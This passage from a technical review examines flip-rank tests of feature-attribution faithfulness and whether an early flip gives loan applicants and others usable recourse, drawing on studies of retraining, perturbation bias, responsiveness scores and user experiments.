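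The flip rate also depends on the editor. For the general model on full reviews, a random ranking flipped about 30% of predictions with two of the editors and 55.5% with the third. That difference of about 25 points is much larger than any attribution method's lead over the random ranking with the same editor in this setting. The order of the methods was similar across the three editors, whereas the cruder replacements gave inconsistent orders for the general model. But the editors all had the same kind of training, so they could make the same mistakes.

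This test shows whether plausible new text in the chosen places would change the class, but not whether the model relied on the words that were there before. If an editor changes "we saw it on Tuesday" to "we saw it with growing dread", the flip is little evidence of whether the model relied on "on Tuesday". Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that an editor may exploit shortcuts in the model whose prediction it is meant to flip.

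A learned replacement that isn't designed to produce another class has the opposite weakness, because it can restore the removed information. Suppose an income of $60,000 before tax leaves $42,000 as the only plausible after-tax income. Replacing the after-tax income then changes nothing, even for a model that uses only that feature. In the eight-feature example, the best guess for one feature given the other seven is 1.95, close to its original value of 2. The test would then rate a feature as unimportant merely because other features reveal its value.

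Learned replacements can also produce inputs that are unfamiliar to the model. When Hase and colleagues averaged predictions over likely substitute words, accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best simple replacement. Some of the substitutes may have changed the text's meaning, so unfamiliar inputs may not explain the whole drop.

### Retraining after removal

Another remedy is to train a new model on the changed data. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the top-ranked features from every training and test example and trains a new model on what remains. A large fall in accuracy counts as a sign of a good attribution. Many popular methods did no better than ranking features at random.

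*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the test is at fault. ROAR works only if the attribution finds every feature useful for the task, including those the original model ignored. Suppose the original lending model used only after-tax income. A correct attribution ranks it first, ROAR removes it, and the new model learns to make the same decisions from before-tax income. Accuracy does not fall, so the correct attribution fails the test.

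The signs of attribution scores cause a second problem, because ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first. Features with large negative scores remain, and the new model can use them to predict the class. A feature can even get a negative attribution score while supporting the predicted class. If three classes have equal scores, each has a probability of 33%. A feature that adds 1 to the score of class 1 and 2 to that of class 2 lowers the probability of class 1 to 24%, because it favours class 2 more.

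Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked features instead and measuring how much accuracy remains. They also suggest retraining only the last layer, to stay closer to the original model. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. On three small image datasets with 90% of the pixels removed, the plain gradient, a smoothed gradient and integrated gradients all did worse than random under ROAR. When the test kept the top pixels instead, integrated gradients ranked first every time.

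They take this as support for the new test because they expected, on theoretical grounds, that integrated gradients would perform best. This support is weak because their test fills removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, which gives that method an advantage. They defend using the same baseline by arguing that an attribution only makes sense relative to its baseline, and they object to generated replacements partly for that reason.

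Retraining tests whether the selected features carry enough information for some model to do the task. It measures accuracy over a whole dataset and gives no flip rank for any one person, so it cannot show whether an unrealistic input caused a particular flip.

### Controlling how much information remains

A test can also go wrong when it removes more of the input under one attribution than under another. Some tests for language models keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan found that this made a common test of sufficiency almost useless. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and ranked second out of eight methods. Huang and Chan's own method ranked first and kept 62, while most of the gradient-based methods kept about 20.

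Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average probability over the $m$ tokens equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04 average 0.28. Their square roots, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, keep the same order but average 0.47. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results.

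With this correction, random scores came last on average in the sufficiency test for both language models. In the matching comprehensiveness test, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on Llama. In both tests, the real methods mostly had an advantage only when the target was above one half.

The correction allows attributions to be compared after removing equal amounts of text. The text is still unrealistic because the test replaces token representations with zeros, as Huang and Chan acknowledge. The test also measures how much the model's output probabilities change rather than counting flips. The flip test never had this bias, since any two rankings have changed the same number of features at each rank.

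### Telling real rankings from random ones

If the flip rank measures faithfulness well, it should at least give real attributions better scores than random ones. Chan and colleagues checked this for six measures, two of which count flips. For each of three text datasets and two classifiers, they drew 8,000 pairs, each with one ranking from a real attribution method and one random ranking for the same text. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each measure gave the real ranking the better score, averaged over the datasets. The last two measures correlate the attribution scores with the model's probability, one as single tokens are removed and the other as tokens are added back, starting with the least important.

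| Measure | BERT | Smaller network | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether deleting the top token flips the prediction | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |
| Fraction of tokens deleted before the flip | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Correlation, removing single tokens | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Correlation, adding tokens back | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |

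The flip rank divided by the text's length did clearly worse than comprehensiveness and took about eight times as many model runs. Chan and colleagues attribute the worse result to the classifier's bias towards certain classes, which can make a flip less likely however good the ranking is. They recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency instead.

Ties explain part of the gap. A measure gets credit only if it scores the real ranking strictly better, and deleting one token usually doesn't flip the prediction under either ranking, so the first measure scores 8% rather than about 50%. The fraction-of-tokens measure also ties when both rankings flip the prediction at the same token or neither flips it. If a tenth of the pairs were ties, giving half credit for them would raise this measure's BERT score from 67.6% to 72.6%, close to sufficiency's score.

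100% is not the right target either. The study assumes that real attributions are more faithful than random ones, but on some of Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's data, SHAP flipped no more predictions than a random ranking did. A measure could also pass just because it is sensitive to odd text, if removing the words that real attributions rank highest tends to leave odder text than removing random words.

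Still, this is the most direct comparison of flip measures with other measures, and the other measures did better. For one text, a flip rank is weak evidence that a ranking is better than chance. An average over many texts can still distinguish two methods, because a measure that is right in two thirds of pairs becomes reliable over hundreds of pairs.

### Tests on tabular data that did not count flips

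Three studies from 2026 evaluate attributions on tabular data. None of them measured flips, so they show only how related tests behave.

The measure most similar to the flip test is selectivity, which replaces features in ranked order and tracks the model's output. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) used it, among other measures, in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* to compare LIME, SHAP and feature ablation, which scores a feature by replacing it with its mean. They tested 32 datasets and three types of model, and selectivity hardly distinguished the methods. When they grouped the results by model accuracy, the three methods' average scores never differed by more than about 0.04 within a group, while the averages ranged from 0.28 to 0.64 across groups.

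Another measure, the faithfulness estimate, is how well the scores match the effects of changing features. Feature ablation scored much higher on it than the other methods, with group averages of about 0.8 to 1.0 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.2 to 0.6 for SHAP and −0.1 to 0.5 for LIME. Pereira and colleagues suspect that ablation did so well because it works almost the same way as the measure. They consider selectivity the fairer comparison, even though it barely separates the methods. If flip ranks behave similarly, large differences between methods on tabular data are a reason to suspect that one of them matches the perturbation rule.

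A known correct answer would help to settle such disputes, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues construct one without leaving the training data. Each of their three features takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and an input belongs to the positive class when

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6$$

They train a neural network on these data and define a feature's true importance as the change in the network's output when that feature falls by one step. The changed input is always ordinary. They compare attributions with these values and report significant limitations in the nine methods they tested on tabular, image and time-series data.

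Their correct answer describes the effect of very small changes. The best order for flipping a prediction can be different and still be right about the model, because it describes larger changes. For example, if a model's score is exactly the sum above, the input (1, 0.4, 0.9) scores 0.77. The first sine curve is flat at its top, so lowering feature 1 by one step has almost no effect, and the true order of importance is 2, 3, 1. If a flip test sets features to zero in that order, the score falls to 0.62 and then to 0.50, for a flip rank of 2. An order that starts with feature 1 lowers the score to 0.27 in one change, for a flip rank of 1.

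Selbæk and Hammer test explanations without needing a correct answer, by checking whether an explanation contains enough information to predict the model's output. For each feature, they average the attribution scores of people with similar values to get a curve. To predict the model's output for a new person, they read off each curve at that person's value and add up the results. On 13 real datasets, predictors built from SHAP reproduced 80% of the variance in the models' outputs, and those built from LIME reproduced 54%. When they shuffled the values along each curve, the predictions became worse than guessing the model's average output. Some established measures failed a similar check. Infidelity did not distinguish the shuffled explanations from the originals, and measures that reward simple explanations gave the shuffled ones better scores.

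SHAP's large lead over LIME seems to conflict with the flip tests on behavioural data, where the two were almost level. Most of this apparent conflict comes from scale. LIME's scores tend to be too small because the method used to fit its linear model shrinks them. When Selbæk and Hammer allowed one multiplier per curve, LIME rose to 76% and SHAP to 82%. The flip rank doesn't depend on the size of the scores, so this fault would not affect it.

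Their test is also limited when features interact. In the earlier OR example, no sum of separate curves can fully reproduce the model, even if the attribution ranks the two interchangeable features first and gets the best possible flip rank.

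## Whether an early flip gives a person usable recourse

Suppose a lender looks at age, income and debt, with money in thousands of dollars, and approves a loan when

$$0.05 \times \text{income} - 0.02 \times \text{debt} - 0.1 \times \text{age} + 4.5$$

is above zero. A 65-year-old who earns $40,000 and owes $50,000 scores −1.0, so the lender refuses. The average applicant is 45, earns $50,000 and owes $40,000. With that average as the baseline, the SHAP values are −2.0 for age, −0.5 for income and −0.2 for debt.

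If the perturbation rule replaces features with their averages, changing age alone raises the score to 1.0, and the lender approves. SHAP's order therefore gets a flip rank of 1, the best possible. The order is also a fair description of the model, since age did count most against this applicant. But it is useless as advice, because the applicant can't become 20 years younger.

Ranking the features in the order income, debt, age would be more helpful, because the applicant can change their income and debt. But this order gets a flip rank of 3, the worst possible, because setting income and debt to their averages only raises the score to −0.3.

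The applicant does have recourse, since they would score 0.1 with an income of $50,000 and a debt of $20,000. But if reaching those figures takes two years, they will be 67 and score −0.1, so the lender will refuse again. They could be approved at 67 with the same income if they cut the debt to $10,000.

### What recourse requires

Ustun and colleagues look for the cheapest available action that wins approval. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, write a version of this problem for a person $u$ that also includes knock-on effects and requires a realistic result:

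$$\arg\min_{A}\ \text{cost}_u(A; x_u) \quad \text{such that} \quad h(x_u^{CF}) \neq h(x_u),\ \ A \in \mathcal{F}_u,\ \ x_u^{CF} \in \mathcal{P}$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $A$ is the person's action, and $x_u^{CF}$ is the feature values they end up with, including the action's effects on other features. $\mathcal{F}_u$ contains the actions open to that person, and $\mathcal{P}$ contains realistic combinations of feature values.

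The flip test checks that the decision changes but not whether the other two conditions hold, though its count of features partly reflects how hard the changes would be. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) defines recourse as a feasible counterfactual that changes few features, and those only slightly. In *Recourse Bench*, a comparison of 27 recourse methods, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) also list a small number of changes among the usual goals, but warn that such goals can conflict. A single change, such as moving to full-time work, may be harder than three small ones.

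Changing one feature can also change others, which can make a recommendation wasteful or impossible to follow. Budde and colleagues give the example of telling someone to increase both their salary and their savings, although a higher salary would raise their savings anyway. They also distinguish people who can increase their savings directly, perhaps by selling possessions, from people whose savings will grow only if they earn more. As *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out, a counterfactual doesn't explain how to reach the values it lists.

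The limits also differ from person to person. One applicant might easily raise their income, but by no more than 10%, while another can't take on more work because of childcare. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a user study in which participants rejected changes beyond a certain size, which varied by feature, and cited feasibility as the reason. When Budde and colleagues made recourse methods follow individual limits, the recommendations became less realistic and flipped fewer decisions, especially when some features could not be changed at all.

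### Feature responsiveness scores

Instead of asking which features mattered to a refusal, *Feature Responsiveness Scores* asks which ones could reverse it. A person who acts on one feature moves from $x$ to

$$x' = x + v + z(v)$$

where $v$ is the change to feature $j$ and $z(v)$ is its knock-on effect on the others. For example, adding three years to the length of a credit history also adds three years to the person's age. The reachable set $R_j(x)$ contains every $x'$ that the person could reach through feature $j$. Its limits include bounds (between 0 and 12 late payments), directions (a missing recent payment can become a payment, but not the reverse) and logic (no savings balance without a savings account). The feature's responsiveness score is the share of this set that receives the desired prediction:

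$$\mu_j(x) = \frac{1}{|R_j(x)|} \sum_{x' \in R_j(x)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = \hat{y}^{\text{target}}\right]$$

In the paper's example, a model refuses a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor. It would approve them with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would be enough by itself, so having a guarantor scores 1. Age scores 0 because its reachable set is empty.

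For some people every feature scores 0, either because they would have to change several features together or because nothing they can do will help. The paper describes a model that approves loans only for people under 60 with savings of at least $60,000. A 62-year-old with enough savings can never get the loan, but negating the age feature gives a flip rank of 1.

The experiments used three public credit datasets. A US regulator recommends that lenders list up to four reasons for a refusal, so the researchers took the top four features from each of SHAP and LIME. They called a feature responsive if changing it alone could lead to approval. For a logistic regression on the HELOC home-equity data, 77.3% of SHAP's lists and 92.7% of LIME's contained no responsive feature.

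These percentages make the attributions look worse than they were. On that model, 22.2% of refused applicants had no recourse, and another 36.8% had to change at least two features to be approved, so no list could have included a responsive feature for either group. The table excludes both groups, and its last four columns give the percentage of the remaining applicants whose list had at least one responsive feature. "Filtered" lists contain only features that people can change in principle.

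| Dataset and model | Refused applicants with a one-feature route (%) | SHAP | SHAP, filtered | LIME | LIME, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 41.0 | 55 | 72 | 18 | 57 |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 25.3 | 70 | 81 | 27 | 79 |
| German credit, logistic regression | 74.2 | 0 | 47 | 11 | 55 |
| German credit, XGBoost | 68.2 | 1 | 48 | 0 | 43 |
| Give Me Credit, logistic regression | 72.4 | 73 | 92 | 48 | 61 |
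| Give Me Credit, XGBoost | 76.0 | 75 | 91 | 77 | 90 |

The German data are the worst case because people can change only 9 of the 36 features. Filtering helps a lot there, but about half of the lists still contain no feature that would work. Lists built from responsiveness scores never have this problem, but that follows from how the scores are defined.

Responsiveness scores count every reachable value equally, so doubling an income has the same weight as a small raise. The experiments applied only limits that hold for everyone, so the scores are upper bounds for any one person. The scores also leave out people who need a combination of changes. A cumulative flip test could cover these people too if it made only feasible changes.

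### Direction and amount

Even a responsive feature is of little use to an applicant who doesn't know which way to change it or by how much. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* examined this for an XGBoost model that refused 23,459 applicants, sampling 500 values for each feature that a person could change.

Credit utilisation, the share of available credit in use, appeared in 32.3% of SHAP's lists and was responsive in only 10.7% of those. One applicant was using 99% of their credit. The model would approve them if their utilisation were below 50.4% or between 65.1% and 67.7%, so cutting it to 66% would get them approved, but cutting it further to 55% would not.

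Monthly income appeared in 48.1% of SHAP's lists and was responsive in 20.6% of those. In 10.7% of cases, the applicant could get approval only by earning less. One person with a monthly income of 4,100 needed to earn at least 581 less.

Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists had even one feature that was responsive, kept working past some threshold, and worked in the direction people would expect. No list had only such features. A model that is more likely to approve an applicant after a pay cut is probably a bad model, so the attributions are not the only problem, but the applicant can't tell this from the lists. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* shows that complete and linear attributions cannot in general reveal the right direction.

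A feature ranking doesn't tell an applicant which way to change a feature or by how much. The flip test hides this problem because its perturbation rule sets both. For example, the tester may know that the decision flipped when income went from 40 to 61, but an applicant who sees the ranking knows only that income came first.

A change can also satisfy the model without having the promised effect. Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, studied recommendations for lowering insurance premiums. For one flood policyholder, moving belongings to the upper floors lowered the predicted loss ratio from 0.46 to 0.31. But the new prediction was so uncertain that its 80% upper bound was 0.56, above the original prediction. On synthetic data about drivers, only 0.2% to 3.8% of the recommendations from four methods met the paper's reliability requirement at 80% confidence.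 That requirement is strict. A lender that follows its model would approve a changed application even if it failed the requirement, but the applicant could then end up with a loan they can't repay.

### Freezing the features that nobody can change

*Leaf Values as Coordinates* measured how much published success rates depend on impossible changes. Its own method, COACH, copies values from an accepted applicant. One recommendation was to raise the average age of a person's accounts from 38 months to 74, which would have required opening them three years earlier.

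The study labelled each feature by whether people can change it and in which direction. It then took the recommendations of four methods, undid every impossible change, and ran the model again. The table gives the percentage of refused people whom the model then accepted. "Average" covers the three datasets with usable labels.

| Method | Average before | HELOC | Taiwan credit | Adult income | Average after |
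|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COACH, choosing with the limits in mind | 98.9 | 64.8 | 31.5 | 75.2 | 57.2 |
| COACH, limits applied afterwards | 98.9 | 54.7 | 8.7 | 70.8 | 44.7 |
| FACE | 97.3 | 34.3 | 18.7 | 76.7 | 43.2 |
| NICE | 99.3 | 37.2 | 11.5 | 74.0 | 40.9 |
| Feature Tweaking | 92.7 | 20.8 | 9.0 | 89.3 | 39.7 |

NICE fell from first to third among the four methods. Its recommendations are short, changing 14% of the features on HELOC compared with 58% for COACH. According to the study, short recommendations fail because if one of two changes is impossible, the other rarely flips the decision by itself.

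The results support this only weakly. Most of COACH's lead came from taking the limits into account when choosing an accepted applicant, which the study could do only for its own method. When the study applied the limits afterwards, as it did for the other methods, COACH beat NICE by less than four points on average and had the lowest score of all the methods on the Taiwan data, despite its long recommendations.

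For flip ranks, however, the argument about slack is exact. If a ranking's flip rank equals the minimum flip size, no smaller set of changes can flip the prediction under the same rule, so freezing any one of the features changed up to that point undoes the flip. The rankings that do best on the original test therefore lose their early flip if even one of those changes is impossible.

People also often don't need to follow all of a longer recommendation. In simulations where people followed only the three most influential rows of COACH's recommendations, 70% to 100% still got the decision they wanted, depending on the dataset, although these simulations did not freeze any features.

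### Recourse and robustness

One might also want similar people to get similar advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that an attribution can't always provide both recourse and this consistency.

They let $u_f(x, y)$ be the benefit to a person of moving from $x$ to $y$, and assume that the person is satisfied if this is at least $\tau$. The person can move a distance of at most $\delta$ and has to stay within a set of constraints $C(x)$. The points that would satisfy them are

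$$T(x) = \{\, y : \lVert x - y \rVert \leq \delta,\ \ y \in C(x),\ \ u_f(x, y) \geq \tau \,\}$$

An attribution $\varphi_f$ is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever $T(x)$ is not empty,

$$\varphi_f(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some } y \in T(x)$$

The scores must give the direction of a change that works, but not how far to go in that direction. If no change works, the scores can be anything. An attribution is *robust* if it is continuous, so that a tiny change in the person's features never makes the scores jump. The theorem states that, under mild conditions on the benefit and the constraints, some continuous model exists for which no attribution has both properties.

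Their example of a photo check shows why. A website accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Let $x$ be the person's brightness minus the background's, and let the model compute $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose a user needs to raise $f$ by at least 1 and can change $x$ by at most 2.

1. Lowering $x$ by 2 changes the output by $(x-2)^2 - x^2 = 4 - 4x$. This is at least 1 when $x \leq 0.75$.
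2. By symmetry, raising $x$ works when $x \geq -0.75$.
3. Below −0.75, only lowering $x$ works, so the attribution must be negative. Above 0.75, only raising it works, so the attribution must be positive.
4. A continuous attribution that goes from negative to positive has to be zero somewhere in between. But everyone in between has recourse, and a score of zero doesn't point anywhere.

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, is always continuous but doesn't always provide recourse. Its score here is $2x$, so a user whose face exactly matches the background gets a score of zero, which gives no direction for change. A method that returns the nearest accepted input always provides recourse, so its output has to jump between some almost identical users, with one advised to darken their face and the other to brighten it.

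The theorem doesn't apply when there are no constraints and the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that everything on a straight line between two accepted inputs is also accepted. In that case, pointing to the nearest accepted input is both robust and recourse sensitive. This covers linear models such as the one the 65-year-old's lender uses. Fokkema and colleagues expect the two properties to conflict in most non-trivial models, and would give up robustness where they do. But the theorem doesn't show how many people are close to a jump.

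They also suggest returning several attributions, one for each direction that works. In the photo example, users below −0.75 would get "lower", users above 0.75 would get "raise", and everyone in between would get both. The list still changes suddenly at the two boundaries, but by only one option, so users on either side of a boundary always share an option.

### Experiments with people who reapply

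Whether people can act on a ranking is an empirical question. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports three experiments with about 100 participants each. Participants played career counsellors to students whom a company had rejected for an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a logistic regression decided who got in. A counsellor could choose up to four courses over three semesters, each worth one star, and earned a bonus for getting the student accepted quickly.

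In the first experiment, the refusal came with either a counterfactual, which gave the star ratings of a successful application, or reason codes, which listed the three most important skills in order. The model had no data on the course timetable. Following the counterfactual took two semesters in the "aligned" tasks and three in the "misaligned" tasks, although a different choice of courses would have worked in two. The later experiments compared reason codes with a bar chart of feature attributions and with a pair of counterfactuals.

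| Explanation compared with reason codes | Accepted (%) | Semesters, aligned | Semesters, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5 vs 77.2 | 2.00 vs 2.08 | 2.90 vs 2.47 |
| Feature attributions | 81.0 vs 79.2 | 2.09 vs 2.06 | 2.62 vs 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1 vs 72.3 | 2.00 vs 2.01 | 2.95 vs 2.36 |

A single counterfactual did not get significantly more students accepted than a plain list, and it delayed them by almost half a semester when the timetable conflicted with its suggestion. Most participants copied the counterfactual exactly, while more of them looked for a faster route when given reason codes. The bar chart did slightly worse than the list in the misaligned tasks, perhaps because some participants saw a long bar and decided to wait for the top skill's courses.

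Showing two counterfactuals raised acceptance by about 16 points, which gives some support to returning several options. When only one of the two fitted the timetable, participants usually picked it and finished sooner than with reason codes (2.13 semesters against 2.34). Participants preferred every alternative to reason codes by roughly three to one, so judging speed by their preferences would have given the wrong answer.

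These favorable results for rankings come from a task that suited them. Students could improve every skill, more stars always helped, and one course always added one star. The reason codes came from the model's true weights, so they listed skills in the order in which a course would help most. A credit applicant whose list starts with age has none of these advantages. The misaligned timetables were also designed to make following the counterfactuals slow, and the semester averages leave out failed applications.

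### Understanding before recourse

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, object to making recourse the main goal of explanations. They describe a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses a loan, mainly because of age. The applicant would have got the loan if they were five to ten years younger, or with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. The first counterfactual explains the refusal, while the second gives the applicant something to work toward but hides the main reason.

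They worry that advice like this shifts responsibility to the applicant. They compare it to a fire that spread quickly because a landlord had used illegal building materials. The fire might not have spread if the tenants had kept no books or furniture along the walls, but telling them so would be absurd. An applicant who knows that age decided the matter might challenge the bank, while one who hears only about debt will probably pay off debt.

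The argument for recourse, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, is that people need to plan, and knowing what would change a decision gives them more control over their future. The 65-year-old may need a loan more than a legal dispute, and winning the dispute could take longer than paying off the debt.

A lender can tell an applicant in one letter that age counted most and also which income and debt would be enough for approval. But a single ranking has to put either age or income first. The original flip test, which lets age change, is closer to a test of understanding. It should still let age change when an auditor wants to know what drove a decision, so recourse has to be tested separately.

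### A flip test that measures recourse

Such a test would need these changes:

- Freeze the features that the person can't change, but keep them in the ranking and count them. An applicant who reads "age" at the top of a list has used up one of its places.
- Replace the fixed new values with a search over the values that this person can reach, including knock-on effects and the time the changes take.
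- Find the minimum flip size under these limits. If no set of changes works, report the person as having no recourse and leave them out of the comparison between rankings.
- Record the cost of the changes next to their number, using the person's own view of what is difficult where possible. Counterfactual-ability already measures the size of the changes.
- If a method returns several rankings, compare it with methods that return equally many, because the best of five will usually beat a single one.

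For the 65-year-old, suppose that two years is enough to raise their income to $50,000 and cut their debt to $10,000, but no more. Ageing lowers the score from −1.0 to −1.2, the higher income raises it to −0.7, and the lower debt raises it to 0.1. The two orders then swap places:

| Order | Flip rank, average values | Flip rank, reachable values |
|---|---|---|
| Age, income, debt | 1 | 3 |
| Income, debt, age | 3 | 2 |

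The revised test would still credit the ranking for the $50,000 and the $10,000, which the search finds. A low flip rank would show that changing the top-ranked features is a feasible way to get approved, but an applicant who sees only the features' names might never find the changes that work. The explanation should therefore include the new values as well as the ranking. Experiments like those of Upadhyay and colleagues could show whether people then succeed, as long as the list includes some features they can't change.
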